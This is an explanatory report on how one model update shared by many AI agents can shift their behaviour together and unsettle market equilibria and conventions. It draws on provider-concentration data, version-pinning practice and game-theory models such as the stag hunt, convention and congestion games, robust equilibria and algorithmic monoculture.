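# Correlated behavior shifts when many AI agents share one updated model

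## What a shared model update is and how many agents it can reach

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out, such as placing an order or answering an offer, with little human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025 in which 62 percent of respondents reported at least experimenting with agents. Most firms that sell or run agents rent the underlying language model from a handful of companies instead of training their own. When one of those companies changes its model, agents at many unconnected firms can start to behave differently at about the same time. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm or on very similar ones. A narrower question is whether one change to a shared model can break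 a market, or a settled way of doing business, that would survive a change by any single agent.

Suppose 300 firms trade cardboard packaging in an online market, each using one agent to buy or sell, and 200 of those agents call the same company's model. Sellers usually open about 10 percent above the price they want, buyers counter, and the two sides settle in the second round. One Tuesday, the company replaces its model with a version that tends to hold out for a third round. Fifty of the 200 agents stay on the old version because their owners locked that version in their settings. By noon, the other 150 are bargaining differently, although none of their firms decided to change how they bargain.

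If only one agent had changed in this way, it would have lost some deals to quicker rivals, its owner would have corrected it, and the other agents would have kept conceding in the second round. Now that half the market has changed, an agent that still concedes in the second round keeps meeting counterparts that wait for more, so it may do better by waiting too.

The provider is the company that trains or serves the model, and a deployer is a firm that runs an agent on it. A shared update is one change by a provider that alters the model used by many agents at about the same time. If those agents then change their behavior in the same direction, they show a correlated shift. The updated share, *s*, is the fraction of the interacting agents that the update reaches. In the packaging market, the provider serves two thirds of the 300 agents, but the update reaches only 150 of the 300, so *s*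 is 0.5.

### What an update changes inside an agent

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model combined with tools, communication protocols and a memory. The trained language model is called the base model. An agent that buys packaging, for example, also has a prompt with its owner's standing instructions (perhaps "be firm but close quickly"), tools for reading stock levels and sending offers, and a memory of past deals.

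A shared update replaces or alters only the base model. An agent's prompt stays the same, but the new model may give more weight to a word in it, such as "firm". The agent's memory can counteract this change, since a record of fifty deals closed in the second round may lead it to close the next one there too. Two agents on the same base model may therefore respond differently to the same update, and the size of the difference has to be measured.

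Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) note in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers have changed models' weights (the numbers learned in training), safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that a deployer's software calls.

Whether an agent automatically gets a new model version depends on the name it uses to call the model. Providers redirect some names to newer versions. For example, OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes the name chat-latest, which points to the newest model in ChatGPT. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI moved that name to a new version, so every agent calling it got a different base model. OpenAI recommended another model family for production use. An agent can instead call a pinned version, a dated version that newer ones do not automatically replace, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*.

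Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has gone further towards pinning. In 2025 it still offered names ending in "-latest", which it typically moved to each new version within a week, though it advised deployers to use dated versions in production. From the 4.6 generation onward, it ties each model name to one fixed version and gives every new version a new name. Deployers who follow the two companies' advice now rarely have the whole model replaced overnight.

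Pinning does not prevent every change, however. Chishti and colleagues cite an August 2025 incident in which faults on Anthropic's servers degraded Claude Sonnet 4, with routing errors affecting up to 16 percent of requests, while the interface stayed the same. A pin also lasts only as long as the provider keeps the old version running. OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-5.1-codex on July 23, 2026. Such a deadline can itself cause many agents to change at around the same time, because every deployer that has waited must switch by the same day.

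Often the firm that uses an agent does not control which model version it runs on. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models, according to Staufer and colleagues. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), estimates that companies buy 76 percent of their AI applications and build the rest. A software vendor that switches models can thus move all its customers' agents to the new model at once, even if the model provider never changes the model behind a given name.

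### Why agents act alike, and why that differs from changing alike

Many agents moving in the same direction on the same day is weak evidence of a shared update, because other causes produce the same pattern. Suppose packaging prices jump. The cause could be a common shock, such as a fire at a large paper mill. The news reaches every buyer, and all of them bid more without a change in any model. It could also be herding, where a few buyers raise their bids for their own reasons and the rest follow because they infer that these buyers know something. Or the buyers could have overlapping positions and incentives. If they have all let their stocks run down before the same holiday season, they must all restock, even without news or imitation.

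In a well-known case from August 2007, quantitative equity funds with similar positions cut them at the same time, as the independent researcher Kohli (2026) recounts in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. The funds did not need to run copies of the same software for this to happen.

The pattern across agents helps identify the cause. The effects of an update appear among one provider's agents and start when the new version arrives, while a mill fire affects agents on every provider's models. Herding should spread with a delay from the agents that acted first, and forced restocking should follow stock levels. In practice the causes mix, since an update that changes the behavior of 150 agents may lead the other 150 to imitate them.

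Kohli simulated a market with investment agents and fed them a misleadingly pessimistic signal for five days. When the signal reached every provider's agents, prices fell by about 1.2 to 1.3 percent whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares. Provider concentration mattered much more when the signal reached only one provider's agents. Prices then fell by 1.05 percent if that provider served about 80 percent of the agents and by 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent. The simulation explores how an error's effect depends on how many agents it reaches. It doesn't test a real update, because the signal was temporary and went to all of a provider's agents by design.

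Acting alike also differs from changing alike. Let *x*ᵢ be what agent *i* does before an update, such as the opening price it quotes, and *x*ᵢ′ what it does afterwards. Agents act alike when the *x*ᵢ are close together, and they change alike when the differences *d*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ′ − *x*ᵢ have the same sign. Either can happen without the other. If one agent is instructed to bargain hard and another to be generous, their prices may never match, but an update can still lower both by 3 percent. A hundred agents may also quote the same price for a year without ever changing it.

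The market average moves by *s* times the average change among the updated agents. If the 150 updated packaging agents each lower their opening price by 3 percent, the market average falls by 1.5 percent. If all 300 agents instead changed their prices independently, up or down at random, with a typical change of 3 percent, most of the changes would cancel and the average would typically move by 3/√300, or about 0.17 percent.

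Most research on shared models concerns the *x*ᵢ. For example, Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents on similar models that share a weakness to the same inputs. This requires a common input but no update. Similarity at one moment makes a correlated shift more plausible, because the agents share the part that the provider will change, but it does not establish that a shift will occur.

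### Equilibrium and convention

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pattern of behavior in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behavior. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because a driver who switches to the left alone will crash. Driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it, so the choice of side is a convention, meaning one of several workable equilibria. People keep to a convention because they expect everyone else to.

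A pattern can meet this definition and still break down if many agents depart from it together. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right on one morning in 1967, which worked because all drivers switched at once and knew that the others would. A shared update looks more like half the drivers switching sides overnight without telling the rest. In the packaging market, settling in the second round is a convention because settling in the third would also work. How large *s* must be before the old habit stops being worthwhile depends on how much each side loses from a mismatch.

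### How concentrated the providers are

Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025 and found that almost all rely on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Nine of the agents let users choose among providers. The researchers' index counts products, not how much each is used, and it leaves out agents specialized in one field, which would include a dedicated trading or purchasing agent.

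The usual summary of concentration is the Herfindahl index, *H*, the sum of the squared provider shares. It is 1 when one provider serves everyone, and it equals the chance that two agents picked at random from a large population use the same provider. Kohli's calibration takes consumer shares of 80.5, 10.9, 5.9, 1.8 and 1.0 percent, which give

*H* = 0.805² + 0.109² + 0.059² + 0.018² + 0.010² ≈ 0.66.

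Three providers hold 40, 27 and 21 percent of business spending, which leaves 12 percent. The sum of the squared shares is about 0.28 if many small providers split the remainder, and 0.29 if one provider holds all of it.

The consumer figures come from the web analytics company Statcounter. Kohli labels them chatbot usage, but Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) explains that they count referrals, meaning visits to websites that arrive from a chatbot. They therefore exclude conversations that end without a click and agents that negotiate through a software interface. They also exclude Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because it sends no referral data. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), from the marketing firm Momentic, instead uses estimates of visits to the chatbots' own sites by the traffic-measurement company Similarweb. ChatGPT's share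 in September 2026 was 57.4 percent on that count, against 80.5 percent in the Statcounter figures Kohli used for the same month. Kohli regards 0.66 as conservative because several consumer products run on the same underlying models, but the Similarweb data suggest that it could also be far too high.

Business figures are more relevant here, since agents mostly reach their models through paid software interfaces. Tully and colleagues surveyed about 500 U.S. decision-makers for Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. They asked what share of each company's AI workloads ran on each model, weighted the answers by company scale and checked them against published financial results. Anthropic came first with 40 percent. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 executives at very large companies for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Their report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected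 winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, puts OpenAI first with about 56 percent of spending. Part of the gap may come from the samples, because Wang and colleagues left out startups, but each survey also ranked first a company that the firm behind the survey had invested in.

| Source | What it counts | Shares (percent) | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, from Statcounter, September 2026 | Visits that chatbots send to websites | 80.5, 10.9, 5.9, 1.8, 1.0 | 0.66 |
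| Momentic, from Similarweb, October 2026 | Visits to seven chatbots' own sites | 56.6, 24.7, 11.7, 3.5, 1.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Model spending at 100 large companies | about 56 for the largest | at least 0.31 |
| Tully and colleagues, December 2025 | Business spending on models | 40, 27, 21, others 12 | about 0.28 |

More recent business data cannot be used to calculate *H*, which requires shares that add up to one, because some businesses pay more than one provider. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), based on the payments company Ramp's spending records, reports that 43.8 percent of U.S. businesses paid Anthropic and 39.8 percent paid OpenAI in August 2026. Ramp's economist Kharazian had earlier counted 16 percent of businesses paying both, in *Anthropic's breakout month*. The Ramp figures do suggest that the two leaders have similar shares, which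 fits the lower values of *H* better than the consumer figure of 0.66.

### From provider share to updated share

For agents that deal with one another, the most defensible estimate is an *H* near 0.3 and a largest provider with between 40 and 56 percent of the market. The estimate is loose because it relies on spending rather than a count of agents. Much of that spending is on writing software, where Tully and colleagues give Anthropic 54 percent of the market, and programming assistants seldom bargain with anyone. A company may also use several providers, since 81 percent of those that Wang and colleagues surveyed use three or more model families in testing or production. Most importantly, a convention applies within a particular market, where a provider's share may differ greatly from its share of national spending. A provider with 40 percent of national spending might serve 5 percent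 of the agents that trade packaging, or 95 percent if one vendor has sold most of the trade a negotiating tool that uses that provider's model.

Financial supervisors have little information that would fill this gap. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, treats dependence on a few AI suppliers and correlated market behavior as separate vulnerabilities. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 responses to a survey of the board's members. Many authorities reported asking firms about outside AI suppliers, but only a few collected data on correlations.

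Even a correct provider share is only an upper limit on *s*, the share of interacting agents that one provider's update changes. *s* equals the fraction of interacting agents on that provider, times the fraction of those on the updated model, times the fraction of those that take the new version within the period in question. Menlo Ventures (2025) allows a rough estimate of the last two fractions combined. In its mid-2025 survey of 150 technical decision-makers, Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 45 percent of Anthropic's users within a month of release, while the older Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83 to 16 percent. Anthropic then had 32 percent of business usage, so if shares of users match shares of usage, about 14 percent of the whole market (0.32 × 0.45) was on the new model after a month.

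Deployers made most of those switches themselves, over weeks, and 23 percent of the respondents had not switched models at all in the past year. A same-day jump would need another cause, such as a moving name, a change on the provider's servers, a vendor that switches all its customers or a shutdown date. Neither investor's survey separates agents on moving names from agents on pinned versions, so the one-day value of *s* could be well below 14 percent in most markets and far above it where one vendor's tool is standard.

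## When a simultaneous change breaks an equilibrium, in theory

Whether an update that reaches 14 percent of a market does lasting damage depends on what the agents gain or lose by matching one another. Simple games let us calculate the outcome, but the payoffs are hard to measure in a real market.

### What a Nash equilibrium leaves out

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching alone, but several players may gain by switching together. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example in which each player picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, everyone gets 1. If exactly two players pick 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. But if any two players switch together, their payoffs rise from 1 to 2 and everyone else's fall to 0.

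The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced a stricter notion, strong equilibrium, in 1959. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) restates it as a pattern of play in which no coalition can raise every member's payoff by changing what its members do while everyone else plays as before. Aumann wanted to describe the steady state of a game that the same players repeat endlessly.

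Few patterns pass this test, and some that look stable fail it. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two players earn 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because both players would earn more if they switched to cooperation together. However, either player would then gain by defecting again, so the joint switch would not last.

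Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, had already proposed disregarding such short-lived departures. They considered players who can talk freely before the game but cannot make binding promises. A coalition's departure is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition would gain from a further self-enforcing departure. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing departure that benefits all its members. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof.

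Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium both assume that players who change strategies together do so because they benefit. That assumption fits a price-fixing ring better than it fits 150 packaging agents whose base model changed overnight.

### Faulty players

Computer scientists had long worked with a different kind of troublemaker, the machine that breaks down or sends wrong messages for no reason of its own. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, brought that concern into game theory with a pair of definitions:

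- A joint strategy is *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* players can make any of its members better off by departing.
- It is *t*-immune if no player outside a group of up to *t* players becomes worse off, whatever the group does.

A strategy with both properties is (*k*, *t*)-robust, and a Nash equilibrium is a (1, 0)-robust strategy. Resilience concerns the payoffs of agents who deviate, while immunity concerns the payoffs of those who don't. Halpern shows the difference with a group of bargaining agents. If all of them stay at the table, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, so staying is *k*-resilient for every *k*. But it is not even 1-immune, because a single departure cuts the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0.

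Agents that have just received a new model resemble faulty players more than a coalition, because they did not agree on the change and it may well lower their own earnings. So a proof that no coalition would profit from deviating does not show that the market will stay in equilibrium after an update. Abraham and colleagues give an equivalent definition of immunity that fits this case closely. In it, "nature" picks up to *t* players before play starts and changes their preferences arbitrarily. In a market of AI agents, the provider plays the role of nature. The agents are more like a coalition if the provider has a stake in the outcome, for example through its own trading business. Abraham and colleagues considered a similar case, in which one player might "hijack" many nodes of a network. For this reason, they required that no coalition be able to deviate in a way that benefits even one member.

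Immunity is a strict standard. It must hold for every possible group of *t* players and anything they might do, whereas an update reaches one provider's agents and tends to push them in one direction. Even the smallest loss to another player violates it. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) relaxes this by letting a pattern pass if *t* departing players reduce each remaining player's payoff by no more than a tolerance *r*.

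Robust equilibria do not exist in every game, but they can exist when a trusted mediator collects messages from all the players and advises each of them. Halpern summarizes when the players can replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. If they do not know one another's payoffs, a general method requires *n* > 3*k* + 3*t*. For 100 agents and *k* = 1, it tolerates at most 32 faulty agents. If everyone can hear the same broadcast, the condition becomes *n* > 2*k* + 2*t*, which allows 48, though the replacement is then only approximate. One update from a provider that serves 40 of the agents can make more than 32 faulty at once, even though that limit seems ample when agents fail separately.

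None of these definitions determines how the unchanged agents will respond. They might accept a loss and keep behaving the same way, or they might find that their old behavior is no longer their best option.

### The stag hunt

The stag hunt is the standard game for this problem. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a hare alone. In the packaging market, hunting the stag could correspond to sharing an honest demand forecast. If both firms in a pair share, each plans better and earns 4. If only one shares, it earns 0 because it has revealed its position and received nothing in return. A firm that does not share earns 3 whatever its partner does.

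If agents meet in random pairs and a fraction *p* of them share, sharing has an average payoff of 4*p* and playing safe has a payoff of 3. Sharing therefore does at least as well as playing safe only if at least 75 percent of the other agents share.

Cooperation survives if an update switches 10 of 100 sharing agents to playing safe. Each unchanged agent now meets a sharing partner in 89 of 99 possible pairings and earns about 3.6. That is less than the 4 it earned when everyone shared but more than the 3 it would earn by playing safe, so it goes on sharing. The 10 changed agents earn 3 and would earn about 3.6 by sharing again, which gives their owners a reason to correct them.

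If the update switches 40 agents from sharing to playing safe, each remaining sharer meets another sharer in 59 of 99 pairings and earns about 2.4 on average. Playing safe pays 3, so the remaining sharers do better by switching too, and each switch makes sharing less rewarding for the rest. Eventually every agent plays safe and earns 3 instead of 4. The smallest change that causes this is 25 agents, which leaves the remaining sharers with an average of 2.99.

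Universal sharing breaks under an update, but it is still a strong equilibrium. Everyone earns 4, the highest payoff in the game, so no coalition can improve on it. Universal safe play is not a strong equilibrium, because all 100 firms would gain by starting to share together. But it is immune to any number of changed agents, since playing safe earns 3 regardless of what others do, and it is almost impossible to dislodge by accident.

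This also limits what a rollback can achieve. If the provider restores the old model after the other 60 agents have given up sharing, only 40 percent of agents will share, and sharing will earn about 1.6. The 40 restored agents would soon give up too, unless something persuaded at least 35 of the others to start sharing again.

The risk of collapse depends on how many agents change at the same time. If each of the 100 agents has a 5 percent chance of changing on a given day, independently of the rest, then 5 change on average, and the chance that 25 or more do is about 1 in 55 billion. Now suppose 40 of the agents share one model and have a 5 percent chance of all changing together, while the other 60 remain independent. Each agent is as likely to change as before, and the average is still 5, but the chance that 25 or more change on the same day and cause a collapse rises to 5 percent.

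This risk is best tracked by comparing the largest updated share with the share that the market can tolerate. The concentration index *H* measures how much the changed fraction varies. If each provider's update arrives independently with probability *u*, the variance of that fraction is *u*(1 − *u*)*H*. The typical deviation from the average is then 2.2 percentage points for 100 separate agents and 8.9 points for the market with a block of 40. But *H* can rank markets wrongly when there is a threshold. Five providers with 20 percent each give an *H* of 0.20, higher than the 0.166 of the market with one block of 40. None of the five can reach 25 agents alone, so a collapse requires at least two updates on the same day, which has a probability of 2.3 percent.

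That tolerance varies with the payoffs. If joint sharing earns *a* and playing safe earns *b*, sharing survives as long as the fraction of agents updated stays below about 1 − *b*/*a*. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, three quarters of the agents could change before the rest followed. With *a* still at 4, an update reaching 14 percent of the agents would end sharing only if playing safe earned more than 3.44.

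If the same 40 agents instead change over two months, and their owners correct most of the losing ones within days, the market may never have 25 changed agents at once. This is one argument for staged rollouts, in which a provider moves its customers to a new version in batches. The argument fails if the early batches keep the new behavior, because the total then eventually passes 25.

These calculations assume that agents choose whatever earned more. Agents that learn differently can have a different threshold. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), two learning agents played a stag hunt from each point of a 21-by-21 grid of initial behaviors. They ended up cooperating from 27.0 percent of the starting points when each agent adjusted only to its own payoff, and from 42.6 percent when the learning rule also took account of how the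 other agent was learning. The experiment did not involve an update, but an update would in effect move a population to a new starting point. Where the population ends up would depend partly on how the agents, or their owners, learn from results.

### Two conventions that work equally well

In a pure convention game, unlike the stag hunt, no pattern is better than another, and the players lose only when they follow different ones. For example, agents can quote prices with or without delivery. Either convention works if both sides use it, but a deal fails if they differ.

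Everyone starts by quoting without delivery, and an update switches a share *s* to quoting with it. A random pair contains one agent of each kind with probability

*s*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)*s* = 2*s*(1 − *s*).

The share of deals that fail is 18 percent at *s* = 0.1, peaks at 50 percent at *s* = 0.5, and falls back to 18 percent at *s* = 0.9. It is zero when the update reaches everyone, because the whole market then follows the new convention. The largest provider therefore doesn't always cause the most failed deals, and one with 90 percent of the agents causes as many as one with 10 percent.

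If a share *s* of the agents has updated, an updated agent fails to match in a fraction 1 − *s* of its meetings and an unchanged agent in a fraction *s*, so agents in the smaller group lose more. When *s* is below one half, the updated agents have reason to go back, and when it is above one half, the unchanged agents have reason to switch. If the new convention is better than the old one, that threshold is lower. For example, if matching on the new convention is worth 2 and matching on the old one is worth 1, the unchanged agents gain by switching once *s* exceeds one third.

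More deals can fail than under random pairing, because buyers deal only with sellers and the two sides may use different tools. If an update reaches all 150 buyers and none of the 150 sellers, *s* is still 0.5, but every deal fails instead of half of them. If the updated agents instead trade only with one another, no deals fail.

For a convention, a gradual rollout can do more harm than a sudden one, because agents using the old convention meet agents using the new one while it is under way. If the updated share *s* rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a month and nobody adapts, a third of meetings that month fail. A complete overnight switch avoids this loss. So the advice to go slowly, which follows from the stag hunt, is wrong here unless agents can recognize a partner's convention and adapt to it.

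### Games that reward acting differently

Congestion reverses the payoffs of a coordination game, so players do worse when they make the same choice. Two drivers who pick the same road slow each other down, and investors who all sell the same asset get a worse price. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) defines two games, one in which the payoff is the rate at which players agree and another in which it is one minus that rate.

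Suppose that the agents book freight with carrier A or carrier B, and that each agent's payoff is the share of agents using the other carrier. With half on each, everyone earns 0.5, which is the best average available. An update then makes a share *s* of the agents, drawn equally from both carriers, choose A. The fraction on A rises to (1 + *s*)/2, and the average payoff becomes

2 × (1 + *s*)/2 × (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 − *s*²)/2.

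The loss is *s*²/2, so small updates barely matter, and a complete update brings the average payoff to zero.

| Updated share *s* | Stag hunt: payoff from still sharing (safe play earns 3) | Convention: meetings that fail | Congestion: average payoff (best 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 18% | 0.495 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 48% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 18% | 0.095 |
| 1.0 | no sharers left | 0% | 0 |

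The figures describe the market right after the update, before any agent reacts. In the stag hunt, reactions make a large update worse because unchanged agents follow the changed ones. With congestion, unchanged agents move the other way. If 40 updated agents all choose carrier A, 70 of 100 agents are there at first. The unchanged agents on A can earn more on B, and once 20 of them switch, the market is evenly split again. Unchanged agents can offset any update up to *s* = 0.5. Above that, there are too few of them to restore the balance, even if they all use B.

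To offset a shift, however, agents have to notice it. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) models firms that have limited places to fill and rank a shared pool of applicants with the same algorithm. If every firm pursues the highest scorers, they compete for the same people, and the welfare lost compared with strategic hiring grows in proportion to the number of firms. If firms respond to one another in turn, they spread out and come close to the best possible result. But a firm generally cannot tell from its own hiring records how many rivals want a particular candidate, so the platform would have to reveal this. The model has one common ranking throughout and no update, but it suggests that the unchanged half of a freight market might fail to offset a shift if each agent sees only its own bookings.

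### Identical agents that learn

Agents that share a model may also struggle to spread out across different choices in the first place. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove this in *The Symmetry Trap* (2026) for symmetric anti-coordination games, where players have interchangeable roles and do best by choosing differently. Their agents have the same parameters, start from the same initial values and learn by gradient steps, with each agent repeatedly adjusting its behavior in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest.

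A two-agent version shows why the agents get stuck. Each agent earns 1 if the two choose different carriers and 0 otherwise. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be their probabilities of choosing A. Each agent's expected payoff is *q*₁(1 − *q*₂) + (1 − *q*₁)*q*₂. This payoff changes at the rate 1 − 2*q*₂ as agent 1 raises *q*₁, and 1 − 2*q*₁ as agent 2 raises *q*₂. If the probabilities start out equal, the two rates are equal too, so the agents always make identical adjustments. Both probabilities settle at one half, where the agents choose the same carrier half the time and earn 0.5 each on average.

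If one agent instead starts at 0.51 and the other at 0.49, the rates are 0.02 and −0.02. The probabilities move apart until one agent always uses A, the other always uses B, and both earn 1. The point at one half is called a saddle, which means that agents move toward it if they are exactly alike but away from it if they differ.

Karuturi and colleagues call the resulting loss of welfare the Price of Monoculture, and they extend the result to many players and to continuous choices. They also derive a minimum level of diversity that agents need to escape the trap. In the two-agent example any difference is enough, so the minimum depends on features that the example lacks. They tested the theory on simple learning agents, on language models in repeated Hawk-Dove games (where aggression is the better choice only against an opponent that yields) and on competing firms that choose how much to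 produce. Welfare was significantly lower when the agents were identical, and outcomes changed abruptly near the predicted thresholds.

The proof's assumptions fit deployed agents only partly. Most agents that trade or negotiate do not adjust their models' parameters while they work, and their different prompts and memories can provide the small initial difference that lets them separate. But agents can also have this problem without learning. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) considers indistinguishable players, such as self-driving cars running the same software, that must follow the same strategy in equivalent positions. Such players can still randomize, and they collide less often when they have more options. For example, two agents that pick at random among ten carriers choose different ones 90 percent of the time.

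The Symmetry Trap concerns agents that are alike from the start rather than agents that change in the same way, so applying it to updates is an inference. If firms have trained their own variants of a model and the differences between those variants keep their agents from colliding, an update that puts every firm back on one standard model could remove those differences and make the agents collide. Differences stored in prompts and memories would survive the update.

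### When a changed style looks like a broken promise

Many business relationships last because each side can punish the other later. The classic strategy for such repeated games is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's previous move. Halpern notes that it does very well in tournaments between computer programs. Its weakness is that a player using it reacts to what they believe the partner did.

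A buyer and a seller that play Moreno and Wooders's prisoner's dilemma every week, both using tit-for-tat, each earn 1 per week while they cooperate. If the buyer once mistakes a cooperative offer for a tough one, it plays tough the next week. The seller copies that a week later, after the buyer has returned to cooperation, and the two then take turns punishing each other. Each earns 2 one week and −1 the next, an average of 0.5.

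An update can cause a more persistent error. Suppose the seller's new model concedes as much as the old one but words its offers more bluntly, and the buyer reads every blunt offer as tough. The buyer now responds with toughness every week, the seller copies it, and both earn 0. From then on the seller really is tough, so the buyer's record of past deals supports its mistake. A more forgiving buyer that retaliates only after two tough weeks in a row would not react to a single misreading, but a lasting change of style would still make it retaliate.

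How many relationships suffer depends on whether updated agents understand one another. If they do, problems arise only in pairs of one updated and one unchanged agent. When a share *s* of agents has been updated, these make up 2*s*(1 − *s*) of random pairs, or 48 percent at *s* = 0.4. If updated agents misread one another, perhaps because their memories lead them to expect the old style, every pair with at least one updated agent is at risk. That is 1 − (1 − *s*)² of pairs, or 64 percent at the same *s*, and it rises to 100 percent when every agent has the new model.

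*Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) analyzes strategies that contribute to a common good only if enough other players do. Unintended defections provoke retaliation and can end a cooperative phase. Each strategy is stable when the rate of mistakes is above zero but low enough, and more tolerant strategies remain stable at higher rates. But the average rate is a poor guide to the effect of a shared update, which can change several players at once. In a group of ten where each member keeps contributing as long as no more than two others stop, scattered mistakes will rarely add up to three at once. An update that makes four members stop contributing crosses the limit immediately, even if such updates are so rare that the average rate of mistakes stays low.

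### Rare mistakes over the long run

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, model a population in which strategies with higher current payoffs spread, but agents occasionally switch strategies at random. They call these random switches mutations. The population can stay near one equilibrium for a very long time, until enough mutations coincide to move it to another. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial part of its time there as mutations become very rare. The economist Peyton Young published a closely related theory in the same year.

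Counting mutations shows which equilibrium prevails in the long run. In the forecast-sharing market, 25 simultaneous mutations end universal sharing, and 75 are needed to restore it. If each mutation has a small probability ε, the chances of these two events shrink roughly like ε²⁵ and ε⁷⁵. As ε falls, the return to sharing becomes far rarer than the exit, so the population spends nearly all its time playing safe. Kandori and colleagues prove more generally that, in large populations playing symmetric two-strategy games of this kind, the long-run equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, whose strategy earns more when half the population plays each way. Here that strategy is playing safe, which earns 3 at an even split, while sharing earns 2.

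The "long run" here can be longer than any market will last. If each agent has a 5 percent chance of mutating each day, and changed agents return to sharing before the next day, it would take about 150 million years on average for 25 of the market's 100 agents to mutate together. The theory is right that universal sharing is the more fragile pattern, but the difference would not be noticeable on a human timescale.

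Both the ranking and the waiting time depend on agents making mistakes independently. If 40 agents mutate as a block with the same daily probability, the average wait falls to about 20 days. A single update still could not return the market to sharing, because even if all 40 agents shared again, it would be 35 agents short. If one provider served 80 agents, a single update could move the market in either direction. Counting mutations would then favor neither equilibrium, and the time the market spent in each would depend on how often the provider's updates pushed towards sharing or away from it. *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where groups of any size can move together. In that model, a single mistake is enough to move the population between any two of the patterns in which it could otherwise settle.

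According to van Damme and Weibull (2000), Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that selecting one equilibrium also depends on restricting how mutation rates vary between states of the population. If agents make far fewer mistakes in one equilibrium than in the other, the selected equilibrium can change. Van Damme and Weibull recovered the result of Kandori and colleagues by letting players reduce their mistakes through effort, so that they take more care where mistakes would lower their payoffs more.

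That defense is harder to apply to a shared update, because the provider makes the change but does not bear the losses in the packaging market. A deployer can test new versions and pin an old one, but this removes only one agent from the block of 40. The deployer takes on the full burden of the precaution, while the other 39 agents will still change together, well above the 25 that are enough to end cooperation.

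## How alike agents on shared models act: monoculture theory and measurements

In the forecast-sharing market, the 40 agents that share a model move together by assumption. Real agents on one model are less uniform, at least partly because a language model often gives different answers to the same request. Research on how similarly such systems act began with hiring and lending, where outsiders can count decisions and mistakes.

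### Why a better shared ranking can produce worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyze two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or use a ranking from a vendor. The firms' own evaluators make independent mistakes, while the vendor gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

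Suppose one of three applicants is good, worth 1 to the firm that hires them, and the other two are worth almost nothing. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking's probability is divided by φ for each pair of applicants in the wrong order, so a higher φ means a more accurate ranking. Suppose also that each firm's own evaluator has φ = 2, which puts the good applicant first 57.1 percent of the time, and that the vendor's ranking has φ = 2.2, which does so 60.2 percent of the time.

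| Rankings in use | Chance that a given firm hires the good applicant | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| One uses the vendor's, one its own | 46.3% with the vendor's, 43.1% with its own | 89.4% |
| Both use the vendor's | 43.8% | 87.6% |

Each firm does better by using the vendor's ranking whatever the other firm does, so both use it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. This prisoner's dilemma arises even though the shared ranking is more accurate and works as intended.

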